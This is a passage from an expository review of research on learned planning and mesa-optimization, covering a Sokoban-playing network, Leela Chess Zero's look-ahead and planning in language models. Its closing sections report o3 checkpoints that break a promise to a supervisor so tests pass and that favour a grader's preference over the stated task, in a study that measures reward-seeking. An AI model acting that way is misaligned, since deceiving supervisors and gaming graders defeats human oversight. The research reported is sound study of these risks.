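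In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict which way a box would next move from a square, using the network's activations at that square. The probes predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The researchers also edited the activations so that the probe indicated a different direction. On average, the box followed the edit 49.3 percent of the time. In 82.5 percent of cases, at least one of the alternative directions worked.

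They also found an explanation for why the agent sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. During these circles the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar times in other levels. Making the agent wait six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. Training had apparently favored the circles because they gave the network time to complete its plan before an irreversible push.

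Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. They used a probe but could not find a value for each plan. The time the network needed for a level also did not correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

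In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues reached a different conclusion about a DRC network they had trained. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their probes showed routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they met. They compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at the same time.

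To test whether the plans control behavior, researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then edited the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of the walking levels and 56 to 81 percent of the pushing levels. Edits with random directions worked much less often.

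Another set of levels shows why thinking time helps. In each level, one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target first earns a point but blocks the corridor. The network made this mistake in all 200 levels when it had to act immediately, but it solved the vast majority after waiting for some steps.

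The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples of plans changing. In one, the network planned a short route that would have blocked a corridor, then replaced it with a longer route that worked. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it. These changes suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but the probes could not show what caused the changes.

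### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the network's planning to its weights. They examined all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study and classified 59 as "path channels", which store future moves. If the box-right channel is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will probably go right. Researchers can therefore read the planned route directly from these channels, without probes.

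A route starts at the objects on the board. Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the player by activating path channels on nearby squares. Others, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen these fragments. A simplified update for the box-right channel $R$ at row $r$ and column $c$ would be

$$R(r,c) \leftarrow f\big(w\,R(r,c-1) + w\,R(r,c+1) + v\,D(r-1,c) - u\,D(r,c) + I(r,c)\big)$$

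Here $D$ is the box-down channel, $I$ is the direct effect of the objects on the board, and $f$ keeps the result within a fixed range. The real network spreads this computation over many channels and layers and also includes the other two directions.

The first term extends a route forward. A box pushed right from column $c-1$ arrives at column $c$, where it can continue to the right. The second term extends a route backward from a target. If the route includes a push right from column $c+1$, pushing the box right from column $c$ brings it there. The third term allows a route to turn, since a box pushed down from the row above also arrives at this square. In the trained network, the weights for turns are smaller than those for going straight, so routes turn mainly when they can't continue straight.

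These kernels encode where a box will be after each push, so they contain part of a model of the game, although nobody trained the network to predict box positions. Negative values from walls keep routes from running through them, and other negative values stop a route at its target.

The negative values also let the network abandon a dead end. On a 20 × 20 board, a route growing backward from a target reached a fork and continued straight, because straight extensions are stronger. It then turned and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the route to the fork and weakened that branch. The other branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box.

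Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by forcing the value at the wall to be positive. The dead end remained, and the planned route ran through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Changing the sign prevented the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases for channels that store distant moves and 48.9 percent for channels that store moves in roughly the next ten steps. The second figure may be lower because negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions.

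One of these is competition, which the term $-u\,D(r,c)$ represents. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so a small advantage grows until one direction remains. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both appeared at first, but one took over within a few steps. When they removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

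Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Competition between the two moves would erase one of them, so the network stores the later move in a separate long-term channel until the first box has passed.

Other kernels turn a box's route into a route for the player, who has to stand behind the box to push it. The last group of channels picks out the move at the player's current square and copies it across the whole board, where the output layer reads it.

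### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues first tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. At each step, they erased what a group of channels had stored and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Part of this difference could have come from erasing more channels, so they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

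Next, they edited the channels at 10,000 points in the game and measured how often they could make the agent take a different move.

| Edited activations | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that copy the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
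| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
| Player probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The top two scores are weak evidence of planning, since those channels lie just before the output and would control the next move in almost any network. The score for the box channels is more informative because those channels store moves well before the agent makes them. The player channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, but the researchers also included situations where it was, which lowered the score.

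Understanding the mechanism also helped Taufeeque and colleagues fix a failure on large boards. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on a 40 × 40 board its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Because the researchers knew which weights update and maintain the routes, they could multiply those weights by a constant, and the network solved the level without retraining. The main text of the paper gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on a 40 × 40 board, so 1.2 is probably correct.

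Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition. All of them had the DRC design, so we can't tell from this result whether other kinds of networks would learn the same method. The explanation also doesn't cover how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can unexpectedly change its plan.

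### The claim of an agentic mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They use "agentic" to exclude cases such as in-context regression. They argue that the Sokoban network plans internally and has a learned value function, which they locate in the strength of the path channels. Targets raise this strength, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the strongest route.

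They add that this internal value differs from the training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 points per step, but the path channels don't weaken when a route is longer. If the claim is right, the network is a harmless example of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues predicted.

The network clearly meets the first criterion on the checklist for search, which is representing candidates. In the level with two equally good routes, it represented both at once, then kept only one. This goes beyond the 2024 study, which found no sign of simultaneous plans. The candidates are parts of routes for single boxes, not complete solutions to the level, but a search can work with partial plans.

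It is less clear whether the network *evaluates* its candidate routes. A route's activation reflects whether the route starts at a box, reaches a target and avoids walls, which are sensible criteria. But the same activation also represents the route itself, and it depends on details unrelated to the route's quality. A straight route gets more activation than one with turns, and slightly uneven weights favor one direction over another when two routes are otherwise equal.

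The evidence is strongest for feedback. A wall at the end of a route weakens the route's earlier squares, which lets a different route grow. The reversed-sign experiment shows that the network depends on this process, which has no counterpart in the addition circuit.

The network fits the last item, a separable and retargetable objective, least well. Moving a target on the board changes where the routes end, so the network takes its destinations from its input, as a route planner does. But its standard for a good route is spread over the kernels. Making the network keep boxes off the targets, or prefer routes with few turns, would require changing the weights that build the routes. The edits by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues changed which moves the network planned but left its standard for comparing routes unchanged.

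### Short routes without a preference for them

The missing step penalty also supports another interpretation, that the network runs a fixed spreading procedure and has no internal objective for ranking routes. The network usually chooses short routes, but no part of the process described so far measures length. If routes grow by one square per round from each end, a 7-square route is complete after four rounds and a 13-square route after seven. The shorter route is complete first and suppresses the longer one.

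Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by placing a 13-square route and a 7-square route in the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which reached the target with more activation. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The six extra pushes on the long route would have lost 0.6 points in training, so a network that ranked finished routes by expected reward should have chosen the short route both times.

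A result from Bush and colleagues fits this reading too. After the network had formed a plan, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. In some levels the network switched to the new route, but in others it kept the old one. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. Competition would have this effect, because an established route suppresses new ones before the network can compare their lengths.

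They also showed the network boards without a player, where no action was possible, and it still drew routes between boxes and targets. They see this as evidence that the network searches with the goal of connecting them. We would equally expect this result if boxes and targets simply trigger the spread of activation wherever they appear.

On this reading, calling the activation a "value" adds little. The strongest route wins because the channels suppress each other, so saying that the network chooses the route it values most only restates how the competition works. The trivial utility function has the same defect. But researchers can identify the activation's causes in advance, so the objection is not decisive. They knew that walls produce negative values, and could therefore predict that changing the sign at a wall would preserve a dead-end route.

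The network might also represent length in its critic, which the CoinRun agents have too. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, its estimate depends on the length of the plan, but this estimate doesn't feed back into the channels where the routes compete.

The timing argument does not rule out that the network is searching. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, explores all squares one step from the start, then all squares two steps away, and so on. It finds a shortest route without comparing the lengths of complete routes, because it reaches nearer squares first. It does need a test for whether a square is the goal, and the Sokoban network has something similar in the kernels that respond to targets. Unlike DT-Net, the Sokoban network also selects one route when there are two.

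Both readings describe the same mechanism but differ on what counts as an objective. The experiments support the claim that reward training produced an internal search, in which the network represents and then drops alternatives. They give less support to the label "mesa-optimizer", because it is unclear whether the network has the explicit objective that the 2019 definition requires. The label fits if "connect a box to a target without crossing a wall" counts as such an objective, but if the objective must be a score that the network computes for each route and uses to choose between them, the path channels don't contain one.

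The risk from this network is small under either reading. Its plans consist of moves in four directions on a grid, so it can't represent a plan to influence its designers or avoid retraining. But it could fail as in the red-door example if every target in training had been red and the kernels had learned to start routes at anything red. Unlike Barnett's lander, it could then use the same machinery to work out unfamiliar routes, around walls and out of dead ends, that deliver boxes to the wrong squares.

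## Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network learned from rewards and had no planner to copy. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, contains a network that learned by imitating the results of a tree search. This network still plays strong chess without the search, and in some positions it represents moves several turns ahead.

### Learning from a search

In normal play, Leela combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. The network's policy head gives each legal move a probability, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. At each position in the tree, the search gives every legal move $a$ a score and follows the move with the highest one:

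$$\text{score}_a = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average evaluation of the positions beyond move $a$, $P_a$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries across all moves. The factor $c$ controls how strongly the search favors probable and rarely tried moves. The search tries a probable move early, but keeps trying it only if the positions beyond it receive good evaluations.

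Leela's developers train the policy head on these visit counts. If the search tried three moves 600, 150 and 50 times, the policy head should give them probabilities of 75, 18.75 and 6.25 percent. Training reduces the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\,\log \pi_a$$

where $\pi_a$ is the probability that the policy head gives to move $a$.

The visit counts summarize a search but don't include the lines it examined. A network could match the counts by learning which kinds of moves usually succeed, by looking ahead internally, or both. It makes one forward pass through 15 layers, which is far less computation than the search uses to evaluate hundreds of positions.

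### Traces of future moves

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without the search. The network alone reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and a move's logit depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

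The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count the moves of both players, so the rook move is the third.

Their first experiment used activation patching. They changed each board slightly, for example by removing a pawn, in a way that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the changed board. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle,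 excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered them by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

The second experiment tested an attention head called L12H12, which often carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set this connection to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million numbers in the network's attention. The log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

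Other heads carry information between squares that a particular piece can move between. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square. For instance, information about a future rook on h4 could no longer reach the squares the rook would attack. In 60 percent of puzzles whose winning line continues past the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the best evidence that the network works out some consequences of a future move, because the information spreads from a square that the piece has not yet reached.

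Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the network's activations and the first move's landing square. The probe was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. The first two experiments show that the network also uses this information.

These results apply only to difficult puzzles that Leela solves. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, so part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices.

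### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had only a small effect, and a probe located that square only slightly better than in a network with random weights. The limit of the network's look-ahead is probably close to seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent.

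Head L12H12 also carries information back from these later moves, but its role depends on the arrangement of squares, and for some arrangements it does almost nothing. It is most active when the opponent captures on the square where the player's piece has just landed and the player then moves somewhere else. It responds to this pattern both at the start of the line and two moves later, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at several depths.

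A future move can influence the output without any search. Suppose a network had learned the rule "sacrifice the knight on g6 if a rook can then reach h4". Its activations on h4 would affect its output, and a probe could find h4 in them, but the network would not have tried any other line. The results for the piece-movement heads make a single memorized rule less likely, because the network appears to combine reusable knowledge of how pieces move. But Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

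Testing a network on variants of chess gives some indirect evidence about whether it searches internally. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examines a different network, trained to copy moves. The network reliably made legal moves in very unusual positions, but it only partly adapted its strategy to variants such as Horde, in which one side has only pawns, and it played worse than engines that search. This result doesn't rule out an internal search, because a search that depended on learned evaluations could have the same weakness.

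### Whether the network compares lines

Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play per puzzle. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

Cruz tested whether alternative lines affect Leela's choice of move, using 609 puzzles selected from about four million. In each puzzle, Leela rated two first moves similarly, and each move began a different three-move line. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, so both lines affected its choice.

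This effect doesn't require the network to compare the lines internally. The probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's logit automatically raises the probability of the others. With only two moves, the probability of $A$ is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(o_A-o_B)}}$$

If the logits $o_A$ and $o_B$ are both 1, each move has a probability of 50 percent. If patching lowers $o_B$ to 0 and leaves $o_A$ unchanged, the probability of $A$ rises to 73 percent, even if the network evaluated each line independently.

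A newer Leela network seems to handle rival moves largely separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the network's computation into features, which are patterns of activity that are easier to interpret than single neurons. The paper compares the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves in a position. On average, the two moves shared 7.05 percent of the combined set, or about 13 features. When the network was confident, the overlap fell to 1.63 percent, and removing features behind one move had little effect on those behind the other.

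Assessing moves in parallel could still count as search, since the 2019 definition does not require several rounds of evaluation. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues took a position where White can capture a pawn on h7 with checkmate and edited the network's activations as if a black rook defended that pawn. The probability of the capture fell from 28.8 to 9.3 percent. This shows that the move's score depended on whether the pawn was defended, but that is a fact about the current board, and a heuristic could use it without following any line of moves.

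The chess experiments don't show the network generating a bad line of play, evaluating it as bad, and dropping it for that reason. In Sokoban, by contrast, researchers could watch the network abandon a dead end and could trace the cause to the wall.

### Solutions that the last layers override

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised with further experiments), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found that Leela often drops *good* moves. They read a move from every layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and applying the policy head to what remained. Among difficult puzzles like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct first move was the top choice at some middle or late layer but not in the output. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of them, and in 68.3 percent Leela replaced the correct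 move with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and probes identified that square with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. To test whether the correct move depended on look-ahead, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the L12H12 connection displaced the move from first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections. Information can take other paths, so 29.9 percent is a lower bound on how often the move depended on look-ahead, but heuristics may have produced some of the other solutions.

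To find out what overrode the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves affected king safety and threats, using scoring terms from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The late layers increasingly favored safe moves. They then calculated which change in activations would make Leela more strongly favor moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

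This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but the steering did more than recover answers Leela had already found at an earlier layer. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with steering also solved 34.4 percent of those it had not solved at any layer. Puzzles reward aggression because their solutions are often sacrifices, and although steering led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had failed before, it also made Leela fail 129 it had solved.

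Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela learned this caution from the search it was trained to imitate. They ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the correct move. The training objective would therefore have favored that move if these positions had come up in training. The researchers suggest that the network learned a preference that is usually right and applied it to rare positions where it is wrong.

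When the researchers gave the value head the position after each move, it also rated the correct move above the one Leela chose in 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles. As with the critic in the CoinRun agents, an investigator who took the value head for the objective behind the network's choices would often mispredict those choices. The value head's average estimate of the winning chance rose from 21.6 percent before the correct move to 75.6 percent after it, so it did not predict the win in advance.

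An external search can use those later evaluations to correct the policy. The table shows how often the full engine found the first move of a forgotten puzzle when it could examine only a limited number of positions. The last column uses the policy from one layer before the end.

| Positions examined | Normal policy | Policy without the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
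| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Even if Leela's look-ahead were a complete search, it would not control the output in these puzzles. The 2019 definition requires the scores of the options to determine what the system selects, but here a competing preference determines the move. Someone who had correctly identified the look-ahead circuit would therefore mistakenly expect the network to play the right move. An observer who saw only the network's move could conclude that it was unable to find the right one.

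The last layer is useful on the whole, though. In a tournament between the layers, the full policy earned a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for the policy without it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) found a similar conflict between puzzles and whole games in a stronger Leela network. The network solved 93.9 percent of 100,000 puzzles in a single pass, and the solution was its second choice in 71 percent of its failures. Further training through games against itself, with no search, raised the score to 94.9 percent without weakening its play. Training on puzzles alone improved its puzzle score more but lowered its rating in games by about 260 points.

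## Fixed procedures and planning in large language models

The networks that play Sokoban and chess each learned a single game. A large language model trains on many kinds of text, so it may use a simple rule for one problem and plan ahead for another. It runs one forward pass for each token it writes, where a token is a word, part of a word or a short number. We start with addition because we can compare the results with the Fourier circuit for modular addition.

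### Three accounts of addition

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four language models add, subtract, multiply and divide. The models had learned from ordinary text, with no extra training in arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce correct answers.

Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each has a small effect, and together they give 158 the highest logit. The researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

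Researchers tested this account by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. This was true at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics had probably not replaced an earlier method.

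Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found waves instead. They studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent a number $a$ by its size and by its position on four circles:

$$\Big[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

GPT-J represents a number as a helix, which combines a line with a circle. When GPT-J adds $a$ and $b$, attention copies their helices to the last position in the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard this as a version of the clock algorithm.

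To test the helix, researchers ran GPT-J with a different first number, then replaced that number's activations with an idealized helix for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

The waves also help explain GPT-J's mistakes. More than 70 percent of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Such an answer has the same position as the right one on the circles of 2, 5 and 10. If all four waves had equal strength, the right answer would score 4, an answer off by 10 would score $3 + \cos 36° \approx 3.81$, and an answer off by 1 would score only about 1.12.

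*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses a memorized fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems, for example when it predicts the year of a journal citation from the volume number. Swapping that feature for the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

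### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the difference between the three accounts is in their level of description. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in the first account, part of a wave with period 10 in the second, and part of the exact path in the third. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise say the clock may be one of several methods.

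The two studies differ on whether a model assembles the sum before scoring the answers, or whether the answer emerges only when many separate contributions add up. Both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The helix for $a+b$ is good evidence that GPT-J assembles the sum first, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that creates this helix from those for $a$ and $b$. The helix also fit Llama3.1-8B less well, although that model was the most accurate of the three. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the combined helix only for two-digit addition, while Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and larger numbers.

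The modular addition circuit computes the sum before it scores any answers, which is a strong reason not to call the scoring a search. That reason doesn't apply if the bag of heuristics is the right account, because the scores themselves then determine the answer. Even so, each neuron responds to the two numbers by raising a fixed set of logits, and the model doesn't test a provisional answer and revise it if it fails. The scoring is at most the one-pass filter that Demski treats as the simplest kind of selection.

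### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for planning by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line about a hunger "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. Later passes can read those activations through attention and use the plan without working it out again.

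When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The features also affected words in the middle of the line, such as "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

This is good evidence of planning, since the model represents a future word and writes a line that leads to it, but it is weaker evidence of search. The model represents two candidates, but the experiments don't show that it works out a line for each and compares them. The features might be active because both words rhyme with "grab it", and the model might favor "rabbit" because the first line mentions a carrot. Replacing the planned word does change the line's target, but that doesn't show search either,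 since turning a thermostat's dial also changes its target and a thermostat doesn't search.

### Looking for plans in other models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested the same couplet on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. The paper counts a feature as part of a plan if it promotes a future word and if suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the future word from the output. Gemma ended its line with "habit", but no features met these conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so Gemma apparently improvised.

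On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one problem, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. It wrote a comma partly because the code would later need the number 1, Python's index for the second item. When the researchers suppressed the features for 1, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

Some of their other examples are less convincing. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the feature they identified as planning a "2" in the formula was already active in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. The model has done so little computation by that point that the feature could hardly reflect a worked-out formula, even though suppressing it changed the program.

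*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word also shapes the words leading up to it. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "The capital of Texas", but this doesn't explain why it outputs "is" next, because "is" would follow whatever the capital was. A better test is a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to represent "accountant" in advance to output "an" rather than "a".

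Researchers tested whether models from the Qwen-3 family choose between "a" and "an" based on a word they plan to write next. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Only the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. Suppressing features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed to choose it. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the planned word affects the article mostly through intermediate steps.

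This planning reaches only one word ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the models couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones did not write the line to lead up to it. However, *What's the plan?* (2026) presents evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These results are hard to reconcile because the models and tests differ.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places that control it. To find the places that control the rhyme, researchers replace the activations at one place with those from a run heading for a different rhyme, and check whether the output changes to match. A probe alone can't show that a model plans because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, it could also predict the future output of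 a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no planning.

### Search in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can contain a search that is easy to recognize. For example, a model could carry out the trial program for modular addition by writing down each candidate and whether it passes the test.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a less tidy example. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. One transcript shows the model first considering an honest report that the task is impossible. It then predicts that the tests would fail and the grader would mark this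 as a failure, so it decides to make the promise and break it. The transcript contains two options, a predicted result for one of them, and a choice based on that prediction. The researchers chose it because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

Each forward pass behind such a text may still be a fixed procedure. A pass computes probabilities for the next token from the text so far:

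$$x_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

A language model uses the same weights $\theta$ and the same number of layers in every forward pass. One group of passes can write down a candidate, another can check it, and another can write a different one if the check fails. None of these passes has to compare candidates internally. Similarly, each step of the trial program only subtracts, compares or adds one. The search comes from repeating the steps and feeding each result into the next, and in a language model the text carries the results forward.

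An investigator who examines every layer of a model and finds only heuristics therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't search when it writes at length. Likewise, trial and error in a model's written output doesn't show that the model searches when it answers immediately.

### What counts as the system

The 2019 definition of an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues requires a system to search "internally". Search that a language model writes out as text is internal if we define the system as the model together with the text it has produced, but external if we define the system as a single forward pass.

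The second boundary is more consistent with how we treat other optimizers. Gradient descent repeats one formula, and the Sokoban network applies the same kernels in every round and carries its memory forward. Neither would count as a search if each step had to contain a complete search. A language model's text also serves as memory, although people can read it.

With this boundary, a reasoning model can have candidates, evaluations and feedback. Its designers built the loop that returns each token to the input, but the search is partly learned because they didn't specify the candidates or the rule for dropping them. The designers of TreeQN's tree search, by contrast, specified both.

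The objective is harder to locate. The user often states it in the prompt and can change it by writing a different prompt, much as someone gives a route planner a new destination. Such a search could be powerful without having an objective of its own. The mismatch that concerned Hubinger and colleagues arises if the model evaluates its options by a standard other than the user's stated objective, as in the transcript about the broken promise, where it judged honesty by the grade it would receive.

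The text a model writes may not reveal the standard that determines its output. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, but they had found a different method inside the model. Claude gave that explanation after answering, whereas reasoning written before an answer can affect the answer, because later passes take it as input. Højmark and colleagues warn, however, that such reasoning often doesn't correspond clearly to the model's final action.

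### Testing what a model pursues

Højmark and colleagues therefore tested behavior instead of relying on the text. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a late version of o3 that had to produce a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

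The researchers trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described what the grader and another party preferred. For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks in code while users wanted single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. Stating these preferences in a prompt would have been an unreliable test because a model may disbelieve them or recognize that it is being tested.

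The conflict between the two parties is essential. If a model learned only that the grader liked double quotation marks, it might use them because it inferred that users liked them too. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model shows feature $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

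where $\text{logit}\,R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader.

Across 14 coding tests, this gap grew during o3's training whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed less in conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one condition, the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other they stated the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise about the editing tool, and the last column gives the result of applying the formula to these rates.

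| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
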